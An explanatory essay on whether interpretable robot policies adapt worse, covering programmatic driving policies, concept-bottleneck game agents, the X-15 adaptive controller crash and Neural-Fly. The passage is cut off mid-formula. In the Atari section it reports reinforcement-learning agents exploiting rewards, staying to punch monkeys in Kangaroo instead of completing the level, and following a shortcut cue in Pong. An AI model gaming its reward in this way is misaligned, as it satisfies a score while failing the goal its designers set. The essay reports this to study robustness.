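# Explainability and adaptability in safety-critical robots: does making decisions interpretable reduce how well they adapt?

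## What explaining and adapting mean for a robot, and why they might conflict

A safety-critical robot is one whose mistakes can injure people, such as a driverless car, a drone, a surgical arm or a machine that searches collapsed buildings. Engineers want it to be adaptable, so that it can cope with situations nobody planned for. They also want it to be explainable, so that the people around it can find out why it acts as it does and can rely on it, overrule it or repair it. A common view in the field is that making a robot explainable reduces its adaptability, because a machine simple enough to understand will be too simple to cope with unplanned situations.

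A hospital delivery robot carrying blood samples might come to a corridor flooded by a burst pipe. In its training, every wet floor had a yellow warning sign beside it, but this one has none. The robot could carry on, slow down, turn back for another route, or stop and call a porter. Stopping also has risks, because the samples can spoil and a stationary robot can block a bed. Whatever the robot does, the porter who arrives needs an explanation. If it stopped, for example, the porter needs to know whether it detected the water or stopped for an unrelated reason, and what it will do once someone moves it clear.

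### Policies and explanations

A robot's *policy* is the rule, program or neural network that turns what the robot senses into actions. An *interpretable policy* is one whose own decision steps a person can read, such as "if the wheels slip by more than 5 per cent, drop to walking pace". It also has to be short enough for a person to work through. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) points out that the decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) that researchers extract from neural networks often remain too large for anyone to understand reliably.

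When the policy is a large neural network, the usual option is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision that a separate method produces after the policy has made it. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, approximates the network around a single case with a much simpler model and reports which inputs matter in that model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises LIME and similar tools for blurring correlation and causation. For example, if signs and water always appear together in the hospital robot's data, a post-hoc method may report that the robot slowed for the sign when the network actually responded to the glare on the floor.

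A *faithful explanation* names what actually caused the decision, so changing that cause changes the action. If a sign is given as the reason a robot slowed, we can test the explanation by removing the sign and checking whether the robot still slows.

Some of the newest robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes images and text and outputs robot actions. Some VLAs first write a *reasoning trace*, a text that describes the robot's surroundings and gives a reason for its next action, such as "Floor wet ahead, taking the east corridor." A person can read this trace, but the network might turn east even if the trace were different. The trace therefore counts as a faithful explanation only if someone has altered it and watched the action change.

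### Four kinds of adaptability

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a robot was trained on and those it meets in use. The unmarked puddle is a small example. People use "adaptable" for at least four responses to distribution shift.

- *Generalisation* means acting well under distribution shift without any change to the policy. The robot slows for the unmarked water although it has only ever met water with a sign.
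- *Online adaptation* means that the controller changes its own parameters while the robot is running. After the first skid it lowers its estimate of the floor's grip and brakes earlier for the rest of the corridor.
- *Update after deployment* means that engineers retrain or reprogram a robot already in use, for instance by adding that night's recordings to the training data.
- *Recovery* means getting from a failure or an unplanned situation back to safe operation, alone or with human help. Here the porter reads the display, takes manual control and steers the robot out.

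Making a robot interpretable could weaken one of these kinds of adaptation and improve another. For example, a fixed three-line rule doesn't adapt online, but an engineer may be able to correct it in an afternoon. A claim that interpretable robots "adapt worse" is therefore hard to assess unless we know which kind of adaptation it refers to.

### Where the trade-off claim comes from

The best-known statement of the trade-off is a chart in Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The chart comes from slides for an August 2016 briefing, where the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, presented a new explainable AI programme to possible contractors. It plots learning techniques, from neural networks to decision trees, by prediction accuracy and explainability, and labels the explainability scale "notional". In *DARPA's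 Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable technique and decision trees the reverse.

The chart is weak evidence about a robot in a flooded corridor. DARPA drew it to show that it wanted to buy new techniques that would be more explainable and still perform well, and neither axis measures adaptability. The programme's robots were simulated drones, and the plan was for an operator to review a drone's behaviour after the mission. The slides include "How do I correct an error?" among users' questions, but the evaluation plan lists correcting errors under "extra credit".

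Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the idea that accuracy must be traded for interpretability a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She observes that the chart of this trade-off has no units on its axes and is not based on data, and she questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, with a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, yet the two had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results exposed faults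 in the data, and repairing them improved the predictions more than any choice of algorithm did.

She expects such cases because a finite dataset usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy (the Rashomon set), and if that set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable one. She also argues that explaining a black box afterwards cannot fully succeed, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also match the predictions but misstate their cause. For example, the explanation for a model that uses age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in her data, could be "predicted to be arrested because they are black", although race is not among the model's inputs.

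It is less clear how far this applies to robots. Rudin's strongest cases use tables of meaningful data, whereas a robot works with camera images and joint angles. She grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. Her argument there relies on networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of known examples, and these had so far been about as accurate as the networks they modified. She also allows that a complete black box may be necessary in some field, though she had not encountered such a field.

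The dispute has since become more practical. When the DARPA programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported evidence in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021) that explainability can improve performance, possibly because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance, though they noted that this may not hold in every case. Researchers have also begun to measure the trade-off task by task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) plots reward against interpretability in each simulated environment for linear formulas, decision trees of different sizes and small neural networks.

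*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) still calls the trade-off "fundamental", but claims to avoid it. Its method evolves short lists of if-then rules through random variation and selection, and deducts points for every extra condition. On CartPole, a simulation in which a cart must keep a pole upright, it found a single rule: push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity above −0.30, otherwise push left. That rule earned the maximum score of 500, as did a neural network with over 30,000 parameters trained by deep Q-learning (DQN). The rules beat the network on two other toy problems. However, the paper compared the rules with only one neural method, in three small simulations, and did not test the policies in conditions different from those they were trained in.

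### What the mathematics settles

There is a sound argument inside the trade-off claim, and it is short. Rudin describes an interpretable model as usually one "constrained in model form", and a constraint leaves fewer policies to choose from. Let Π be the set of all policies a designer could use, R the readable ones among them, and J(π, W) the average score of policy π in world W. Since R is part of Π,

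max of J(π, W) over R ≤ max of J(π, W) over Π.

Readable policies are a subset of all possible policies, so in the training environment, the best policy overall must score at least as well as the best readable one.

The inequality does not give the size of the gap, which may be zero, as on CartPole. It also compares the best possible policies, which training may not find. On MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley, the BASIL rules averaged −88.7 and the neural network −108.2 (higher is better). A large enough network can imitate a handful of rules almost exactly, so training almost certainly did not find the best network.

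The inequality holds in any single world, including a shifted one, but only for policies chosen for that world. This limit matters for adaptation because a robot enters the shifted world with a policy chosen for the training world, and we can't use the inequality to rank two such policies there. Suppose the hospital can choose between a neural network that slows the robot when the camera shows a yellow sign and a readable rule that slows it when the wheels slip. The invented scores below give the percentage of deliveries that arrive safely and on time.

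| Policy (invented numbers) | Training world: every wet floor has a sign | Shifted world: burst pipe, no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, relies on the sign | 96 | 60 |
| Readable rule, relies on wheel slip | 91 | 88 |

The network does better in training because it detects the sign early, whereas the rule responds only after the first skid. Without signs, the rule does better. Some other network would do at least as well as the rule in the flooded corridor, but the training scores would not have led anyone to pick it. A different shift could just as easily widen the network's lead. If the hospital lays a new floor on which the slip sensor reads too low, the rule fails, but the network can still use the signs.

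A simple model can predict better or worse than a complex one when conditions change, as an example from house prices rather than robotics shows. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a neural network trained to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and a linear formula trained to mimic the network. Within that range, the formula's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. Neither model had seen the poorest or richest tenth in training. The formula's error was still 0.128 larger in the poorest tenth, but it was 0.086 smaller in the richest.

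The models in Rudin's Rashomon set perform almost equally well on the training data but can make different predictions on other data. Choosing a readable one may therefore barely affect performance in training but make it much better or worse when the data shift.

### How interpretability could hurt adaptation

Requiring a robot's decisions to be interpretable harms adaptation most directly by reducing the choice of policies. A short rule may leave out a cue that would have prevented a failure, such as glare on the floor or the sound of running water. Experiments with readable programs in simulated racing offer some evidence of how much this matters.

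A fixed set of concepts creates a related danger. Some designs force every decision through a *concept layer*, a stage in the network whose units stand for named concepts such as "person" or "clear floor". If no unit stands for water, the robot has to classify the flooded corridor as something else. The display will then give a legible reason for a wrong decision, which could mislead the porter.

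Explaining also takes time, at least when the robot writes out its reasoning before it acts. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels three metres if it spends two seconds writing a reasoning trace without braking.

Checking a policy can also keep a robot from adapting. People who check a policy line by line, or approve it under the law, check one particular version. Online adaptation replaces that version while the robot runs, and so do updates after deployment, so a requirement that behaviour be checked can easily become a ban on change. This harm comes more from the checking than from the readability, and an opaque policy under the same rules would face it too, perhaps more severely, because its versions are harder to compare than those of a short program, where a reviewer can see which line is new.

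### How it could help

A readable policy may rest on fewer misleading inputs. Rudin recounts a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" printed on some images, which described the X-ray machine and not the patient. Such a network could be less accurate at a hospital with different equipment. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the fault. But it would not have prevented the fault, because someone still has to read the model's rules and object to the bad ones. The rule "slow down at yellow signs" is easy to read, and it still fails in the flooded corridor.

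Trying to explain a system's decisions may also reveal errors before they do harm. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from the DARPA programme. The team had trained a DQN to play the arcade game Amidar about as well as a person, and wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have gone straight on". The explanations made no sense. After much debugging, the team began to suspect the network rather than the explanation tool, so they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere. The score fell sharply every time. Despite its high score in the normal game, the network had only memorised good moves for familiar positions, and there was no general reason for those moves that an explanation could give.

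The same team's later tests are a reason not to give readability too much credit. When the pole in CartPole started from a far wider range of positions than in training, a network trained with another algorithm, PPO, kept it up for the full 500 steps in 92 per cent of trials, against 82 per cent for a DQN. Both networks are opaque, so the training method alone made the difference. The only neural network used for comparison in the BASIL experiments was therefore of a type already known to be brittle.

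A reader can find faults in a short policy without running it. The BASIL list for MountainCar has five rules, which the program checks in order until one applies. The fourth applies whenever the car's position is below 0.60, and the car never gets past that point on this track, so the fifth rule is never used. The other four amount, nearly everywhere, to "push in the direction the car is already moving", a strategy nobody could identify from a glance at a policy with 30,000 parameters.

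It is less certain that explanations can predict how neural networks behave in new situations. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small networks on artificial tasks that they could solve perfectly by more than one rule. Internal patterns recorded on familiar data predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar data. Some of these patterns worked against the rule they predicted, so a pattern can be useful for predicting behaviour without explaining it faithfully. Simplified post-hoc explanations are weakest when a robot meets something new. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that, even if the model stays the same, a modest shift towards the rare cases an explanation gets wrong exposes its hidden error. As a hypothetical example, if an explanation is wrong in 2 per cent of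 cases, and a shift draws one case in five from exactly that region, the error rate rises to 0.8 × 2 + 20 = 21.6 per cent.

An interpretable rule may also be easier to correct. If the hospital's rule reacts too late to a wet floor, an engineer can lower the slip threshold from 5 per cent to 3 and see at once what else that line affects. Correcting a neural network would require new examples, retraining and new tests to check whether anything else had changed. The porter benefits too, to a lesser extent. If a display reads "stopped: wheel slip", and wheel slip really was the cause, he knows to dry the wheels or take the other corridor.

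## Readable programs against neural networks in simulated racing and games

Simulators are the easiest place to test whether readable policies generalise worse than opaque ones. Researchers can train a short program and a neural network on the same task, move both to a new situation, and count the failures. In early experiments on racing and grid puzzles, the programs generalised much better. Later experiments found that small changes in training often let neural networks catch up, which made it less clear how much of the programs' lead came from readability.

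### How to find a driving program

The racing experiments use TORCS, an open-source car simulator. In its practice mode, a driver receives readings from 29 sensors and controls the steering and accelerator. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Abhinav Verma and colleagues, presented neurally directed program search (NDPS), a method for finding driving programs that people can read.

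NDPS searches among programs written in a small language whose basic unit is the PID controller, a feedback rule common in industrial machinery. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds three terms, which depend on the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the change since the last reading. A program is either a single PID controller or a set of if-then-else rules that choose between several.

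*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) includes one such program, which controls acceleration. The program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 (in scaled units) if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration is 3.97 times the shortfall from that target, plus 0.01 times the sum of recent shortfalls, minus 48.79 times the latest rise in engine speed.

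Suppose the car is on the centre line and its engine speed has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40. The 0.04 shortfall from the target contributes 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.16, the rise subtracts 0.49, and the sum of recent shortfalls adds almost nothing. The program therefore eases off before the engine reaches its target. A person can work this out by hand, and can also see that the program takes no account of the road ahead, so it can't slow down for an approaching bend and has to hold an engine speed that suits both bends and straights.

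To find such a program, NDPS starts with a neural driver trained by reinforcement learning and records what it does in many situations. NDPS then generates candidate programs by brute-force search and tunes the numbers in each to imitate the neural driver as closely as possible. It keeps the candidate that drives best and tries small changes to it, scoring each version on both its driving and its agreement with the neural driver. The successor method in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also restrains the neural driver during training, so that it doesn't learn to drive in a way that no program in the language could copy.

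### Lap times on unfamiliar tracks

Verma and colleagues trained drivers on two tracks, G-Track-1 and the harder Aalborg, and tested each driver on two unfamiliar tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues later compared those results with those of their own neural drivers, which they had trained to be more cautious.

| Track | Program (NDPS) | Original neural driver | Cautious neural driver |
|---|---|---|---|
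| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (all finished) |

On the training tracks, the original neural driver was faster than the program, by 7 seconds on G-Track-1 and 49 seconds on Aalborg. On the four unfamiliar tracks, the neural driver never completed a lap, while the program finished all four. Video clips that accompany *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* show the network steering erratically and the program steering smoothly, even on the training track.

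These results come from only three networks and three programs, a small sample for a simulator as variable as TORCS. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* used 25 random seeds (training runs with different random starting points) and notes that TORCS can give different results even with the same seed.

### A more cautious neural driver

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed because they drove too fast. If a driver learns on a track where it never has to slow down, it will enter sharp bends too quickly, whether it is a program or a network. During training, the neural driver collects this reward at every step:

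β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards speed along the track, and the other two penalise moving sideways and straying from the centre. Verma and colleagues had set β to 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues halved it.

Halving β changes when speed is worthwhile. For a car at 20 degrees to the track and 0.2 from the centre line, each extra unit of speed changes the reward by 0.94 − 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.40 when β is 1. When β is 0.5, the change is 0.47 − 0.34 − 0.20 = −0.07, so the driver does better by slowing down until the car is straight.

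Of the cautious networks that learned to finish G-Track-1, 76 per cent also finished G-Track-2 and 69 per cent finished E-Road. However, only 13 of the 30 training runs produced a network that could finish G-Track-1, so only a third of all runs produced one that could also finish G-Track-2. When the training track was Aalborg, four of 15 runs succeeded, and all four networks also finished both unfamiliar tracks. Engineers can discard a network that fails on its training track before anyone relies on it. But all 13 networks finished G-Track-1, so that result could not show which of them would crash on other tracks.

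It is less clear whether caution also explains why the programs did well. On G-Track-1 the programs were 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks and still finished both unfamiliar tracks, so driving slowly can't be the whole reason. After training on Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the programs on every track, and none of them crashed. With only three programs, their perfect record could also be due to chance. If each had a 76 per cent chance of finishing G-Track-2, all three would finish about 44 per cent of the time. Comparing the two sets of networks is also imperfect, because the original results date from 2018 and the training may have differed in more than the reward.

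Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would crash too if the search found ones that scored better on the training track. Restricting the choice of policies can lower the best training score, but if they are right, it also kept the programs from becoming too specialised.

### From small grids to large ones

Caution matters less in Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. A typical Karel program is "if there is a marker here, pick it up and move forward". In 2021, Dweep Trivedi and colleagues introduced LEAPS ("learning embeddings for latent program synthesis"), a method that searches for such programs. It generates many random programs and trains a neural network to represent each one as a list of numbers, so that programs with similar behaviour have similar lists. To solve a task, LEAPS samples some lists, turns them back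 into programs and runs them, then samples again near the lists whose programs performed best.

Rajabpour and colleagues compared the LEAPS programs with three kinds of neural network. One network received the whole grid as input. The other two, like the programs, received only the cells around the robot. One of these had a built-in memory (an LSTM), and the other was a simple network that also received the robot's last action. All of them trained on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and were then tested on 100 × 100 grids. The table gives average scores on the large grids; a perfect score is 1.

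| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network with memory | Simple network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The network that saw the whole grid solved StairClimber and Maze perfectly at the small size but failed completely at the large one. A robot that sees only nearby cells can escape a maze of any size by following the right-hand wall, and that strategy is harder to learn from a view of the whole map. Knowing its last action also helps the robot, because a staircase looks the same whether it is going up or down.

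Sparse inputs weren't enough by themselves. The network with memory also received only nearby cells as input, but it often failed even on the small grids, probably because it was harder to train. The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two others.

Sparse inputs can also make a network easier to read. Karel programs rely on four yes-or-no facts: whether the way is clear ahead, to the left and to the right, and whether a marker is present. A network that receives only those facts and its last action, which is one of five, has at most 2⁴ × 5 = 80 possible inputs after its first move, so an engineer could print its response to every one.

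### Where programs or networks still failed

Neither approach worked in Harvester on the large grid. The network that received the whole grid as input scored 0.90 on the small version and zero on the large one, and the programs' score fell from 0.45 to zero.

Both kinds of policy also struggled with a parking task, in which a car must pull out from between two parked cars. The readable policy is a short list of modes, such as "forward and left", with conditions for switching between them, such as the car in front being too close. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The neural networks' average success rate fell from 86 per cent in training to 18 per cent in the test, and the readable policies' fell from 26 per cent to 16. However, two of the 30 readable policies solved all 100 test positions, and none of the 15 networks did.

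Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a task that should favour programs, a maze with wide corridors where following a wall doesn't work. A language model wrote and revised candidate programs, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start and keeps a queue of places to visit next. That program solved every test maze, on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids, while a neural network with memory averaged about 0.1 on both sizes. This was a single run. The program could also read the full map and the position of the goal, although the task is meant for a robot that senses only the cells around it. The result is good evidence that a correct algorithm works at any size, but weaker evidence about how programs and networks compare when they have equal information.

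### Games made easier

When an agent fails on a harder version of a task, the added difficulty alone may explain the failure. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents on modified Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. The games' source code is not public, so their HackAtari software overwrites values in a game's memory while it runs. It can stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, or remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

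The deep agents, whose policies are neural networks, had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. Many lost most of their score when the games changed. The score of one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, fell from 31 to about 8 in Freeway when the cars stopped, from 13,525 to zero in Kangaroo without enemies, and from 391 to 4 in Breakout when the paddle and ball turned red.

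For comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online (134 according to their results section). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. Scores rose in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in MsPacman, where it rearranged the maze.

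SCoBots lost the least, about 20 per cent overall. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents these agents, which use the concept layers described earlier to decide in readable stages. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, and functions written by people turn the list into relations such as distance and speed. A decision tree then picks the action. In Skiing, for example, one branch steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network on the relations, then copied its behaviour into the tree.

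IMPALA, an opaque agent that trains a network on many copies of a game at once, stayed above the level of professional human players on average in the altered games. It still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. These results can't be used to rank IMPALA against the SCoBots, because the SCoBots' 20 per cent measures how much they lost, while IMPALA's comparison with professionals measures how well it still played.

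The SCoBots' inputs explain part of their success. Colour changes had little effect on any agent that received objects instead of raw pixels, including several whose policies were ordinary neural networks. All of these agents coped less well with gameplay changes, although the SCoBots' performance fell by less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games.

### The Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

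In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBot that played the game well and found that it chose its moves from the distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The agent had learned a shortcut, a cue that works in training only because it accompanies the real one, like the yellow signs beside the hospital's wet floors.

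The deep agents that played Pong had the same weakness, but nobody had noticed it. Importance maps, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that affect a decision, marked both paddles and the ball, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was following the ball. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play, the deep agents fell to the level of random play.

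The SCoBots' performance fell just as far. Their readable tree had not stopped them from learning the shortcut, but it let people see which input to remove. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects, and SCoBots trained on the shorter list could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. They averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before.

Once people know about the shortcut, they can also correct an opaque network. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) used a version of Pong where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. A PPO network trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in the ordinary game but −12.6 against the still opponent, about as well as the human beginners in the same study played. A network trained against the still opponent scored 18.1. But retraining didn't always work. In Kangaroo without enemies,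 PPO scored zero even after training on that version, because it never reached the reward at the top.

In Kangaroo, agents earn more by punching monkeys on the bottom floor than by climbing up to rescue the baby kangaroo, so many of them stay and punch. People can spot this fault by watching the game, without reading a policy, whereas in Pong the agent's play looked correct. Delfosse and colleagues gave their SCoBots an extra reward for approaching the baby, and the agents then completed the level. The deep agents didn't receive that reward, so we can learn little about readability from their failure to finish.

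### What readability adds, and what it costs

In racing and Karel, the programs' advantage came largely from features that networks can also have. A short program has room for only a few inputs, and the driving language made fast but fragile driving hard to express. Networks with sparser inputs or a more cautious reward gained much of the same advantage. In Pong, readability itself helped people find a fault that high scores and importance maps had both hidden.

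To measure how much readability reduces performance, we need to compare a readable policy with an opaque one that has the same inputs. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) did this in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* by training SCoBots with neural policies and then extracting if-then rules from them. When people had cut the inputs down to the relevant ones, the best Pong network scored 19.0 and its rules scored 15.0. With all the inputs, the corresponding network scored 17.4 and its rules only 4.8. In Boxing, the full inputs worked better, and the rules scored 91.2 against 93.0 for the network they came from. With the reduced inputs, the rules scored 67.2, so cutting inputs can also remove something a policy needs. These scores come from the original games and don't show whether the rules or the networks would adapt better to a change.

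### What simulated games leave out

All these experiments test generalisation. No policy adjusts itself while it runs, and nobody has to take over from a failing one. A crash in TORCS means only a lost lap, so researchers can train 30 drivers and discard 17. The changes tested are also known in advance and usually affect one thing at a time, whereas a real robot may face an unfamiliar road, bad weather and a worn sensor all at once.

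Simulators also provide clean measurements. The driving program receives its distance from the centre line directly, and the original SCoBots read the positions of objects from the game's memory. A robot has to estimate distances and positions from cameras and other sensors, and its readable rules depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

Grandien and colleagues tested this by replacing the perfect object list with a detector that learned to find objects in the image. In Pong, the best score for a set of rules fell only slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4, but in Boxing it fell from 91.2 to 51.8. They didn't train an agent for Skiing, but the detector labelled many trees in that game as the player. With such a detector, the rule "steer right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away" would be as readable as before, but the distance might be measured from a tree instead of the player.

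## Aircraft and drones that retune their controllers in flight

The racing and game policies did not change after training. Since the 1950s, aircraft engineers have worked on controllers that keep changing during flight, because the same movement of the tail has very different effects at different speeds and altitudes. A person may understand how such a controller changes and still not know its current settings when they have to take over.

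### How the X-15 set its own gains

The X-15 was a single-seat rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet. At that height the air is so thin that moving the tail did almost nothing, so small rockets turned the aircraft instead. As the plane descended, the air thickened quickly and the tail became effective again.

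A controller's *gain* sets how strongly it responds to an error. In the X-15, the gain was the number of degrees the tail moved for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. With a gain of 0.5, an unwanted rotation of 4 degrees per second moved the tail by 2 degrees. A low gain corrects too weakly in thin air, while a high gain overcorrects in thick air and makes the aircraft oscillate.

On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that set its own. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, the MH-96 raised the gain until the system was just starting to oscillate, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a set size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, reconstructed the signal that drove these changes:

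y = |G δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that keeps only output near half a cycle per second, where instability was likely to appear, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. If k is 0.3 degrees and the filtered output reaches 0.5 degrees, y is 0.2 and the gain falls; if the output reaches only 0.1 degrees, y is −0.2 and the gain rises.

This rule is easy to understand, and the engineers could use it without precise knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The MH-96 flew 65 times. NASA considered the X-15-3 better than the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, largely because its high gain damped unwanted motion earlier in the descent.

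### What the pilots could not feel

The gain often differed from its ideal value, but pilots usually could not tell. They generally did not notice failed electronic components either, because duplicate circuits and the changing gain compensated for the failures.

The MH-96 also cancelled some effects that pilots relied on as cues. An aircraft normally pitches when the landing gear comes down, which tells the pilot that the gear has moved, but the X-15-3 did not. When slowing for landing, the pilot had to pull the stick back in the other two aircraft but push it forward in the X-15-3, which felt very unnatural. NASA found that pilots liked the automatic corrections but were "somewhat uncomfortable" about losing the cues. The better a controller compensates for a change, the less the pilot can learn about that change from how the aircraft handles.

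Electrical noise could also lower the gain, because the gain changer responded to any signal of the right frequency. On one flight this made the controller perform so badly that the pilot switched to operating the rockets by hand.

### The crash of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. In the timeline that Barshi, Statler and Orr give in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began to arc one minute after launch, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported two malfunction lights. He also switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. During a planned manoeuvre, the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

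Three minutes into the flight, Adams took direct control of the rockets with a separate stick. His corrections suggest he was reading the display as if it were still in its normal mode. About a minute later he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, but it was upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

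The pitch and roll controls shared the same tail surfaces, so a large demand for one could leave nothing for the other. NASA had seen this on two flights when the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and masked the faster oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose instead. The MH-96's rule treated the absence of a visible oscillation as a sign of stability, but saturation could also hide an oscillation.

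The Air Force and NASA board that investigated the crash judged that Adams had confused the roll and yaw indications. It also suspected vertigo. It recommended a heading indicator in the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the aircraft's design and on ground control. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. Ground staff had seen erratic data and unusually large control movements, yet the flight controller told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

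Barshi and colleagues also concluded that the final oscillations would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control. They believe he forgot this required step under an extremely high workload. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) similarly argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the electrical, control and instrument failures substantially affected his decisions. Knowing how the MH-96 adjusted its gain would not have told him that his heading was wrong or that the controller was still engaged.

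### Could a better adaptive controller have saved the flight?

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 and modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and spun, and the MH-96's gains oscillated. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre.

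The modern controller calculates how much of the aircraft's error comes from a tail surface that has already moved as far as it can, and adapts only to the rest. If the aircraft is rotating 5 degrees per second too slowly and this saturation accounts for 3 of them, the controller adapts to the remaining 2. Without this correction, it would keep changing its parameters in response to an error they could not fix.

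Dydek and colleagues claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but their simulation can't support that. The 80 per cent loss is only one way to represent the fault, and the simulation did not reproduce either the excessive rocking of the wings or Adams's recovery from the spin. It also used a simple controller in place of the pilot to follow the planned path, which left out the possibility of a pilot misreading a display. Their longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

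### How Neural-Fly adapts to wind

Modern adaptive controllers can also use neural networks. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built one for a four-rotor drone. Engineers can already calculate the forces on the drone from gravity and its motors. Neural-Fly estimates the remaining force, f, which comes mostly from the air:

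f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) a(w)

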